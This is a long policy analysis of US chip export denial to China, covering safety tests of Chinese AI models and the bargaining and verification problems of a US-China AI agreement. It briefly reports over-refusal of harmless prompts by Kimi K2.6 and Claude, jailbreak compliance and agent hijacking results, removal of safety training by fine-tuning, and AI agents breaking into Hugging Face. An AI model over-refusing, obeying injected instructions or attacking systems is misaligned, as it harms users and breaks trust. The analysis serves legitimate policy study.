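Both countries face risks from models built in China, whatever American companies do with their lead. Chinese models have usually refused fewer dangerous requests than the best American ones, and their developers disclose less about testing. Supporters of chip denial see this as a reason to weaken and delay those models. Critics think a shortage of chips makes Chinese developers less careful and harder for outsiders to influence. Denial could have both effects, in which case the size of each matters.

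### What testers found

The best-known figures date from September 2025, when CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

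Anthropic found a smaller gap on biological weapons. In *Questions for the Record*, its co-founder Clark (2025) told Congress that the same DeepSeek model had refused four of the company's 24 expert-level questions. Two Claude models refused 13 and 12, so they still answered about half. Clark didn't think DeepSeek's models were capable enough to create materially new dangers.

Newer results are mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried hijacked it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software without a stated malicious purpose.

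Part of the gap comes from how companies release their models. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' added safeguards, such as separate programs that block certain topics. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without any such filter. This is a fair measure of the danger, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it the same way. But the comparison probably makes Z.ai's training look more careless than it was.

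Testers had similar concerns about Moonshot's Kimi models. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5 refused requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than American models did. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Kimi K3, released in July, did not stop the model from attempting cyber attacks.

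Kimi K2.6, which came out between those two releases, refused 95 percent of the biology research prompts in *RefusalBench* and 91 percent of the harmless ones. It was barely distinguishing dangerous requests from safe ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had a milder version of the problem, refusing 77 percent of the harmless prompts. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of careful safety work.

Chinese companies also publish little about their safety tests. Anthropic writes that in 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluation results, and that none published results on CBRN risks. Anthropic doesn't name the 13, so the figure is hard to update. Z.ai published no results on safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking when it released GLM-5.2.

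Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, scores American and Chinese models on their risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that risk scores stayed low for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while those for DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's rose sharply and then fell in some areas. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that by May 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stalled. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold. Those scores came from a new version of its monitoring platform, so a change of method may explain part of the rise.

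### Companies that can buy all the chips they want

These results describe how careful Chinese laboratories are, but not why. One way to look for the effect of chip denial is to compare these laboratories with companies that US export rules don't restrict.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers 37 indicators, uses evidence up to 3 June, and scores companies from 0 to 4.3.

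| Company | Overall score | Has published its own safety framework | Restricted by US chip rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | No |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | Yes |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | Yes |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74. Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral average 0.77, although none of them needs a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips. The large gap is between the three leading American companies and everyone else. Plenty of compute doesn't make a company careful, since xAI has some of the world's largest data centres.

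This comparison can't rule out an effect of chip denial. Nine companies is a small sample, and Mistral has much less money than its American rivals. The index also relies mostly on public information, which favours companies that publish a lot. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, though xAI and Mistral didn't answer either.

*RefusalBench* also found larger differences between companies than between countries. DeepSeek's R1 refused almost none of the test prompts, but the same was true of Amazon's Nova Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3.

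Leading American labs have also become less strict about safety, though they have no shortage of chips. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made pausing depend on what competitors did.

### The same laboratories over time

Safety at Chinese labs is difficult to compare before and after the controls, because the United States issued its first chip rule about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. No Chinese company had a record of testing advanced chatbots before then, so a comparison has to use later changes in the rules.

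DeepSeek's safeguards were already weak when it was using Nvidia chips that it had probably bought legally. Clark notes that DeepSeek reported using Nvidia H800s to train V3, the model R1 was built on, and that it likely obtained those chips before the October 2023 rules. R1 refused almost nothing, and the later V3.2 refused 1 percent of the prompts in *RefusalBench*. The refusal rate started so close to zero that it could hardly fall, so these figures would not show any harm from tighter controls.

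Grades in the safety index haven't changed in step with the chip rules either. DeepSeek and the American company xAI both fell from a D to an F between the winter 2025 edition and July 2026, while Alibaba stayed at D-minus. During those months the United States loosened its rules to allow H200 sales, though Chinese companies received few of the chips.

Safety practices at Chinese labs have also improved somewhat. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) listed no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek R1. In its 2026 index, the institute credits Alibaba with being more open than its Chinese peers about signs of misalignment in its models. This autumn, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on the use of Kimi for cyber attacks. These changes came while advanced chips were scarce, so scarcity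 doesn't prevent progress on safety, though it may slow it.

### What Chinese regulation does

China's domestic regulations could hide an effect of chip denial on safety at Chinese labs. According to the safety index, the scores of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect those regulations rather than the companies' own initiative. One reviewer called their reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" in the face of extreme risks. Without the regulations, the Chinese companies' average score might have been well below that of Meta, xAI and Mistral.

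The companies respond most clearly to rules the state enforces. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was heavily censored in Chinese, about as much as DeepSeek's R1-0528. It was much less censored in other languages. Moonshot evidently had enough compute and staff to control what its model said on subjects the government cared about.

Until recently the Chinese government cared less about catastrophic risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. In July 2025 CAICT also tested 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyber attacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT rated nine of them medium risk and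 four lower.

That priority seems to be changing. CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and in September China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks. But this concern has not always led to new legal requirements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that the AI clause China added to its Cybersecurity Law created none.

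Voluntary promises have had less effect. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments similar to those that developers around the world had made in Seoul that year. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025, when it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "yellow lines" that call for stronger safeguards and "red lines" that call for stopping development or deployment. However, the laboratory appears to have little authority to demand other companies' models before release.

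### Less compute for testing

Several Chinese developers made the critics' argument directly to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), whose *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* covers Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July. They said that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners, and that the United States would make more compute available if it really cared about safety. People who want chips have a reason to say this, but the claim is plausible.

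If chip denial weakened safety at Chinese laboratories, a laboratory that lost chips would then devote a smaller share of its compute to safety work or leave less time between the end of training and release. No major Chinese laboratory publishes either figure.

The cost of the tests themselves is a better guide. CAISI's test of hacking safeguards uses 30 requests and 30 jailbreaks. Running each request once without a jailbreak and once with each jailbreak takes 30 × 31 = 930 answers, which any company that serves the public can afford. UK AISI and CAISI's simulated attack on a company network costs much more, because each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Ten attempts could use a billion tokens, but even that would cost only $3,000 at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens.

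A chip shortage is a poor excuse for skipping basic tests. It is an even worse excuse for failing to publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers, since neither requires chips.

Safety research is more vulnerable to chip shortages. To find out which training method makes a model less deceptive, a laboratory may have to train several versions, and those runs compete with work on its next product. If a laboratory with 10,000 chips uses 5 percent of them for safety, halving its supply cuts the chips for that work from 500 to 250, even if its priorities stay the same.

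Engineers' time may matter more to safety than chips do. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories spend a good deal of engineering time adapting models to domestic hardware. Clark cites a report that DeepSeek delayed a model after failed attempts to train it on Huawei chips. Engineers repairing training runs aren't studying how the model behaves, though nobody has shown that they would otherwise do safety work.

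### Distillation

A lab with few chips has a strong reason to distil, because copying a stronger model's outputs takes less compute than finding the same methods by experiment. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. Any company that is behind would be tempted to do the same, so distillation is only partly a response to chip scarcity.

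Training a model on another model's answers could make it more or less safe. A model trained on Claude's answers might learn to refuse dangerous requests as well as to write code. But developers choose which answers to copy, and answers to coding and mathematics problems contain few refusals, so the copy may have much of the original's skill and little of its caution. Its developer would also have a model with dangerous abilities without having run the experiments through which the original laboratory found the problems.

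Testers could measure how distillation affects safety by comparing models of similar ability from one company, trained with different amounts of distilled data. Companies don't disclose those amounts and are unlikely to start, since collecting the data may break another company's terms of use. Public safety tests can't separate the effect of distillation from the effects of a developer's other choices.

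### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights lets a company win users without owning the chips to serve them, because customers can run the model on their own hardware or pay someone else to run it. If chip scarcity were the main reason for open release, companies would publish more when chips were short and less when supply improved.

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. Lead developers told Graylin that their reasons were mostly commercial, and he reports that much of the growth in demand for their models now comes from abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* adds that Beijing gains influence when people around the world build on Chinese technology. Meta and Mistral have also published weights, though neither was denied chips.

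According to Anthropic, some companies have also become less open while chips remained scarce. So scarcity may encourage open release, but it evidently doesn't force it. Developers at the Shanghai conference described Alibaba's more closed approach to some models as a business decision.

Publishing weights poses a fairly clear safety risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's customer service for this, for less than $0.20. The experiment also undid the safety training of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. A company can withdraw a fine-tuning service, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

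Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not prevented attempts at cyber attacks. That left Moonshot four days to fix the safeguards before its planned deadline.

Open models can help defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face last summer, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence because an American model had refused to help, according to Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors.

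### Contact and secrecy

If chip denial cut Chinese researchers off from foreign colleagues, there should be fewer joint projects and less use of shared testing methods. The clearest case is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which brings together much of the city's technical AI research. The United States added it to its Entity List in March 2025. Elmgren and colleagues note that the listing doesn't forbid ordinary scientific contact, but they expect it to discourage researchers who aren't sure what it allows.

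Other evidence suggests that contact has continued. Shanghai AI Laboratory used the UK AI Security Institute's testing software for its risk evaluations, and its methods have moved closer to British and American ones. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet it scored highest of the Chinese companies in the 2026 safety index and was the only one of them to answer the survey.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Chinese owners began releasing less information about their supercomputers after announcements of new systems led to US restrictions in the late 2010s. It adds that the chip controls may have made owners more secretive, especially those with smuggled chips. However, the number of Chinese systems in its database rose again in 2024.

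Secrecy would make a future agreement harder to verify, because a laboratory training on smuggled chips can't let inspectors into its data centre without admitting to the smuggling. Graylin also found that some people willing to cooperate on safety doubted the United States would keep its promises.

### Dependence on the state

A private company that can't buy chips abroad needs help from its government. Paul Triolo, another of Graylin's co-authors, expects the Chinese government to help decide how the chipmaker SMIC divides its growing capacity among Huawei and other chip designers. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Chip denial probably encouraged the state's investment, though Chinese governments also seek stakes in promising companies for other reasons.

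State influence could improve safety if officials made access to domestic chips depend on careful testing. That would reach companies that ignore voluntary commitments. So far, though, Graylin's contacts say that regulators understand "safety" mainly as security and control of information. If so, greater dependence on the state would improve censorship but do little to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. It could also let officials order a company to skip tests and release a model for military use. A written condition on state-allocated chips would be evidence that officials were using them to improve or weaken safety, but none appears to be public.

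### What a delay is worth

The evidence that chip denial weakens and delays Chinese models is stronger than the evidence that it makes their developers less careful, although other causes also contribute to the lag. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking that UK AISI and CAISI had tested, but it gained full control of a target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. It completed a simulated network attack from start to finish in one of ten attempts.

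A delay is useful if defenders use the time to fix security bugs. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and the developers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Criminals can't use bugs that are fixed before a weakly guarded model can find them.

Suppose that without strict chip controls a Chinese lab would publish a dangerous hacking model in month 6, and that defenders will be ready in month 18. The world would be exposed for 12 months. If strict controls delayed the model by three months, exposure would fall to nine months. The controls would reduce total risk unless they made the lab so careless that the risk per month rose by more than a third (12 ÷ 9 = 1.33). If defenders needed until month 36, the same delay would reduce exposure only from 30 months to 27, and an 11 percent rise in monthly risk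 would cancel the benefit.

The example supports chip denial for dangers that defenders can fix quickly, such as software bugs. The case is much weaker for biological weapons, where vaccines and laboratory security may take years. For loss of control, the delay helps only if someone uses it to make progress on alignment and Chinese labs adopt the results. A chip policy that made those labs distrust American research would reduce that benefit.

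Slowing Chinese AI development may also delay caution, if officials and companies take a danger seriously only when their own models reach it. Concordia AI reported in August that several models had crossed an important risk threshold, and within weeks China's regulator warned about loss of control and Z.ai began releasing a model in stages. The timing fits this explanation, but the summer's incidents at American companies could also have prompted the warning and the staged release.

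### A comparison that could decide

Comparing Chinese companies that rented Nvidia chips with those that didn't could show how the November 2026 rule affects safety as well as capability, and would be a much better test than any so far. Alibaba, ByteDance and allegedly Moonshot have relied on chips rented in South-East Asia, while Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei hardware. All four are subject to Chinese regulation, so comparing them with one another largely removes its effect, which a comparison with xAI or Mistral cannot do.

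Testers would give the same unpublished questions to each company's last model from before the rule and its first model trained afterwards. Suppose the companies that relied on rented chips go from answering 50 percent of dangerous biology questions to 65 percent, while the others go from 50 to 55 percent. The best estimate of the rule's effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 10 percentage points. Testers should also record how long each company waited between training and release, which tests it published, and whether it released the weights. If these practices stayed the same while the affected companies' models fell further behind, the case for denial would be much stronger.

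The estimate would probably be too low if companies that lost rented chips bought Huawei's instead, because that would leave fewer for Z.ai and put both groups under pressure. American efforts to stop distillation could also affect some companies more than others. With only a handful of laboratories, a policy change at one company could alone produce a 10-point difference, so testers would need several models from each laboratory.

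An American or British institute could test the claim that Chinese labs lack compute for safety work by offering them time on its own servers, for safety tests only, without sending any chips to China. A lab that was short of compute for testing should accept, unless it feared exposing an unreleased model to a foreign government. Using a model whose weights were already public would remove that fear, and a refusal would then be hard to explain by a shortage of chips.

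## Whether chip denial and mutual limits can work together

Chip denial can slow Chinese laboratories without making them more careful, so Americans who worry about those laboratories may also want an agreement with China. Whether they can have both depends on how denial affects bargaining. The usual framework for that question comes from research on why countries go to war.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen when they destroy things both sides value, so that there should always be some settlement both would prefer to fighting. In his example, two people can agree on how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both are better off with any split that gives each at least $31. Fearon gives two main reasons why they might fight anyway. Each side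 may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't and have a reason to bluff, or neither may be able to rely on the other to keep the bargain later.

### The room for a deal

The same reasoning applies to an AI race, because a race puts at risk something that both countries want. Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States leads, China follows, and the winner gets all the benefits of advanced AI. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 20 percent without a deal and 5 percent with one. If there is no catastrophe, China has a 30 percent chance of winning the race.

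Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 24 percent of the benefits to China, and 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent to the United States. Under a deal, the benefits have a 95 percent chance of surviving to be shared. China should therefore accept any share above 0.24 ÷ 0.95, or about 25 percent, and the United States any share above about 59 percent. Those minimums add up to 84 percent, which leaves 16 percent to bargain over. In practice, a "share" might be a number of chips, access to the other country's models, or a say in the rules.

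Suppose chip denial cuts China's chance of winning to 15 percent. China's minimum falls to about 13 percent and the American minimum rises to about 72 percent, which still leaves about 16 percent to bargain over. The room for a deal is 1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.95, which doesn't depend on China's chance of winning.

Denying China chips can get the United States better terms, which is what people who favour negotiating from strength want. But it makes an agreement more or less likely only if it changes the risk, what each side can check, or whether the two sides keep their promises.

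| Invented case | Least China accepts | Least the US accepts | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 25% | 59% | 16% |
| Denial halves China's chance of winning | 13% | 72% | 16% |
| Denial also makes the race riskier (25% instead of 20%) | 12% | 67% | 21% |
| Denial instead makes cheating easier, so a deal leaves a 12% risk | 14% | 77% | 9% |
| The US thinks denial has cut China's chance to 10%; Beijing still thinks it is 30% | 25% | 76% | None |

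In the third case, a more dangerous race gives both countries a stronger incentive to settle. This is a poor reason to make the race more dangerous, because both would have to live with the extra risk if the talks failed.

The last case is Fearon's problem of private information, which could easily arise over chips. Rhodium Group notes that observers have already disagreed about whether the success of DeepSeek's R1 meant that the controls had failed. Estimates of China's installed compute differ by a factor of five. The two governments can't settle the matter just by telling each other how strong they are, because each would get better terms by exaggerating.

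### Refusing second place

In the second case in the table, China ought to accept 13 percent. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place.

Denial does more harm to the prospects of a deal than the simple model implies if Beijing's minimum doesn't fall as its position weakens, because denial then only raises what Washington demands. Suppose that Beijing would refuse anything below 35 percent, for reasons of national standing, even if it expected to do worse in a race. Without denial, the American minimum is 59 percent, which leaves 6 percent to bargain over. With denial, the American minimum is 72 percent, so the two minimums add up to 107 percent and no deal is possible.

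Fearon doubts that many disputes are impossible to divide, because governments can usually add payments, link one issue to another or take turns. He mentions the dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne, which led to war between France and Prussia in 1870. The two candidates could in principle have alternated, although nobody would have accepted that. Only one country can lead in AI overall, but the United States and China could each lead in different areas. For example, they could accept the same ceiling on training runs while the United States kept many more chips for running its models. A ratio that expired after five years would also be easier for Beijing to accept than a permanent one.

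China's refusal may also be partly a bluff. A country that is behind gets better terms if its rival believes it will never settle for less than equality. But China rejected the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 on similar grounds while it was far weaker than it is now, so American negotiators should take seriously the possibility that the refusal is sincere.

### When the balance is expected to shift

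An agreement that expires in five years raises the question of how strong China will be by then. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a bargain both sides prefer to fighting always exists, but that large, rapid shifts in power can stop them from reaching it. A temporarily strong country could use its strength to lock in an advantage. To prevent that, the weaker country has to promise it at least as much over the coming years. But once the weaker country has grown strong, it will want to break the promise. The stronger country expects this, so it uses its strength while it still has it.

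The United States may be in this position if China's chip factories are catching up. Suppose that an agreement is supposed to last 20 years, and that denial has cut China's chance of winning a race to 15 percent. Racing now is worth 0.8 × 0.85 = 68 percent to the United States. After five years, Chinese-made chips raise China's chance to 45 percent. China could then threaten to leave the agreement, and so push the United States down to what a race would be worth to it by that time, 0.8 × 0.55 = 44 percent. Even if China had let the United States have everything for the first five years (95 percent, after allowing for the remaining risk), the American average would be

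(5 × 95 + 15 × 44) ÷ 20 = 57 percent

The United States would do better by racing now, although both countries would prefer an agreement that China could never reopen.

Without denial, China's chance would have started at 30 percent. Racing would have been worth only 56 percent to the United States, so the same agreement would have been slightly better than racing. In this example, denial prevents the agreement because it makes China much weaker now than it will be later. But if controls on chipmaking tools kept China's later chance down to 20 percent, the American average under the agreement would be 72 percent, and signing would be better than racing even with denial.

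People who want an agreement therefore have a strong reason to treat the two kinds of control differently. Denying China chipmaking tools reduces the later shift in its position that an agreement has to survive. Denying it finished chips weakens its position now and also sends customers to Huawei. If Brookings is right that this speeds up Chinese chipmaking a great deal, denying chips makes an agreement harder to reach, both by weakening China now and by making the later shift larger.

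The shift could also go the other way. Anthropic expects an American lead to grow, and in that case China would have to worry about broken promises. Fearon stresses that a declining country may go to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army, and a Russian promise not to press its advantage in the Balkans would have been worthless because nobody could have enforced it.

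Fearon's remedy is for the rising country to limit its own new strength, since this may prevent an attack on it. For the United States, that would mean accepting a ceiling on its own compute, which a government can't offer while insisting on the largest possible lead.

### How good inspection has to be

Imperfect detection can be enough to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause in which the follower is six months behind and could secretly restart its research. Each country scores 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and isn't caught. A cheater who is caught ends up in the race and scores 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

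Inspections could discourage a calculating government from cheating even if about two in three attempts would still succeed. Officials who want protection against a government that cheats anyway, rather than good odds that nobody will try, would need much more inspection.

Inspectors must also find the cheating early enough for the other country to respond. In the paper's example, a follower six months behind would at first need 12 months to reach the paused American frontier, because a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy. After two years of pause, growth in compute has cut that time to less than six months. As the time shrinks, inspection has to become more intensive, and after about 19 months the pause is no longer sustainable because neither country would pay for the inspection it requires. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and could prove it,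 the limit would be about 25 months, because the pause would be worth more to them.

Chip denial makes a pause easier to monitor, because a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, and inspectors would need to do about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But denial also gives the follower a smaller share of whatever the pause protects, which makes cheating more tempting. When the paper raises the leader's share from 50 to 55 percent, the pause lasts about 11 months instead of 19. These pause lengths come from invented payoffs, so the direction of the change matters more than the numbers.

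### Counting chips

Inspectors would need to know how many AI chips each country had and whether the chips were doing forbidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. A group of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts. When the paper appeared in 2024, about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data-centre power went to ordinary computing. So a government that had the chips could probably hide such a group, and several groups could train one model together.

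A count would begin with each country declaring its chips. Inspectors would visit the sites, check the numbers and install cameras to make sure no chips left. To keep the count up to date, they would also have to watch the factories that make AI chips, of which there are fewer than 20.

New chips could also report roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. The weak point is the chip's secret signing key, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer from a permitted location.

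Showing what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample on computers that both countries trusted. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained time was too short for a forbidden training run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and can account for 98 percent of their time in a month. The other 2 percent is 144,000 chip-hours, enough at full speed for about 10²⁴ operations, the size of training run that Scher and colleagues would ban outright.

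Inspectors could avoid some of this detective work by limiting the connections between groups of chips. The paper describes groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group but very slow links to the outside. Such a group can still send out a model's answers, which are short, but can't exchange the huge volumes of data needed to train across many groups.

Much of this technology isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records already show who used how many chips and for how long. Software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. If chipmakers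 began in January 2027, the meters would come into wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Until then, inspectors would need much more access to the buildings to make up for the missing technology.

### Why Chinese-made chips are harder to count

American officials know most about the chips that Chinese companies rent, because the data centre's owner has the billing records and can cut the customer off. They know less about chips exported legally from the United States, though the seller knows how many it shipped and could build in location checks. Smuggled chips leave some evidence in sales and customs records. Officials have only estimates for chips made in China, based on things like memory supplies and satellite images.

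Closing off renting, exports and smuggling therefore pushes Chinese companies towards the chips that inspectors would find hardest to count. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year. A 10 percent error in inspectors' count of that output could hide 150,000 chips, or 30 groups of 5,000. To count more accurately, inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories, which Beijing regards as strategic assets. Each country would also be unlikely to trust security hardware designed in the other.

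Denial does help inspection in one way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that export controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part for an agreement to work. This helps keep third countries from breaking a limit, but it doesn't help Americans count the chips in China.

An amnesty might recover some of the lost information. The United States could promise not to sanction owners who declare their smuggled chips by a certain date and keep them where inspectors can see them. This would reward smuggling, as supporters of strict controls would object. But the chips are already in China, and an agreement that ignored them would be worth much less.

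### Trade throttling

Because China would probably refuse a deal that limits both countries, Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get one. The bargaining model shows how their proposal differs from chip denial. Suppose, in the case without denial, that failing to agree would also bring a trade conflict in which China would lose 10 percent of the benefits at stake and the United States 5 percent. China's minimum share would fall to 15 percent and the American minimum to 54 percent. The room for a deal would double, from 16 to 32 percent.

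A threat widens the range of deals both sides would accept because the harm happens only if they reach no deal. Chip denial could work the same way if Washington promised to relax it once China signed an agreement and complied with it. Denial that continues whatever China does would not widen that range.

China can also restrict exports. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that the researcher Sam Winter-Levy thought the Trump administration was hesitating to restrict more chipmaking equipment because it feared retaliation, including limits on rare earths. If Washington avoids smaller restrictions for fear of retaliation, Beijing has little reason to believe a larger threat. A threat that both sides believed could produce a deal, but if it failed, the two countries would be in a trade war as well as an AI race.

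A deal signed under pressure may also last only as long as the pressure does. China has been reducing its dependence on American technology for years, and such a threat would give it even more reason to do so. Throttling would therefore work best for an agreement that puts inspectors in place quickly, so that they are already there when the threat weakens.

### Chips in return for safeguards

The United States could offer chips instead of threatening to take something away. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that accept safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a registry that gives every advanced chip its own identity number. Later stages would add records of each change of owner, random audits and security features in the chips. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe made a similar proposal in 2024, called "Chips for Peace" after President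 Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member countries would regulate their own AI companies, share the benefits of safe AI, and stop countries outside the group from undercutting them.

Chips are a good incentive because a government can divide them into small amounts, but nobody can take them back after delivery. The United States could therefore send a batch every few months, after inspectors had reported on the last one. Each batch would be small enough that China gained more by staying in the agreement than by leaving with the chips it had just received.

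The H200 deal is the closest thing to a test of trading chips for conditions. According to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, which quotes Reuters, Chinese buyers facing the American security and non-military conditions had followed guidance from Beijing and still not completed their purchases by May 2026.

This is only weak evidence that Beijing won't accept conditions in return for chips, because the conditions bound only one side. A Chinese official could reject those terms and still accept chips in return for inspections of both countries.

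Simulation results are slightly more hopeful. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), AI agents played the governments and companies involved in the chip dispute. When they could choose their partners, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included members of both the American and Chinese sides. When the experimenters required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 attempts succeeded. The resulting bargains included an exchange of compute for safety measures and a class of weaker chips that both sides could verify, but they excluded the most advanced technology. AI agents are weak evidence of how real governments would behave, but the result suggests that negotiators should start with chips below the frontier.

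### Unequal ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that rivals can agree to unequal limits. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. Japan had asked for a ratio of ten to seven. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams, so the American delegation knew that Tokyo would settle for ten to six, its minimum in Fearon's terms, and held out for that. The American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific made the lower ratio much easier for Japan to accept.

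The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed any for battleships, which take years to build and are difficult to hide. Smaller ships were harder to check, and Japan built heavy cruisers well over the agreed weight. The navies also moved their competition from battleships to cruisers, which the treaty didn't limit in number. A cap on training runs could likewise push the United States and China to compete over how many copies of their models they run.

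A compute ratio could allow China far more compute than it has now while preserving the American lead for some time. Suppose the United States stopped at 20 million H100-equivalents and allowed China 12 million, the same ten-to-six ratio. China has about 2.8 million by the higher estimate. At this year's rate of production, Huawei would need more than ten years to make up the difference, although faster growth would shorten that considerably. Continued chip denial would determine how soon China could reach its limit. Beijing would recognize this, but it might still prefer such a ratio to an unlimited American build-up.

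The United States would find it very hard to stop building data centres, because private companies are building them and most of the work is civilian. Japan's later behaviour is another warning. Its naval officers came to resent the treaty's ratio as a mark of inferiority, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, refusing what could fairly be called "permanent second place". The treaty had saved its members a great deal of money by the time it ended two years later.

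### An agreement that mainly checks the United States

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a fictional scenario in which an American company automates almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war to prevent an American superintelligence. The two countries agree that the United States will slow its AI development and let China verify this. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because most of the chips are there. In return, the United States avoids a war that could turn nuclear. China might also get older American models or some of the economic gains.

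This design fits best with unconditional chip denial. The fewer chips China has, the less there is to inspect, and the United States can keep denying it chips to protect itself against cheating. The design also comes close to Amodei's idea that American companies should slow down by as much as their lead allows, but it adds Chinese inspectors.

Combining chip denial with mutual limits may be the least politically likely option, because an American president would have to let China inspect the country's most valuable data centres while getting almost no access in return. The arrangement would also stop being enough as training methods improve, because the small number of chips in China would become sufficient for dangerous work and American inspectors would then need to be there too.

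### When denial and limits are compatible

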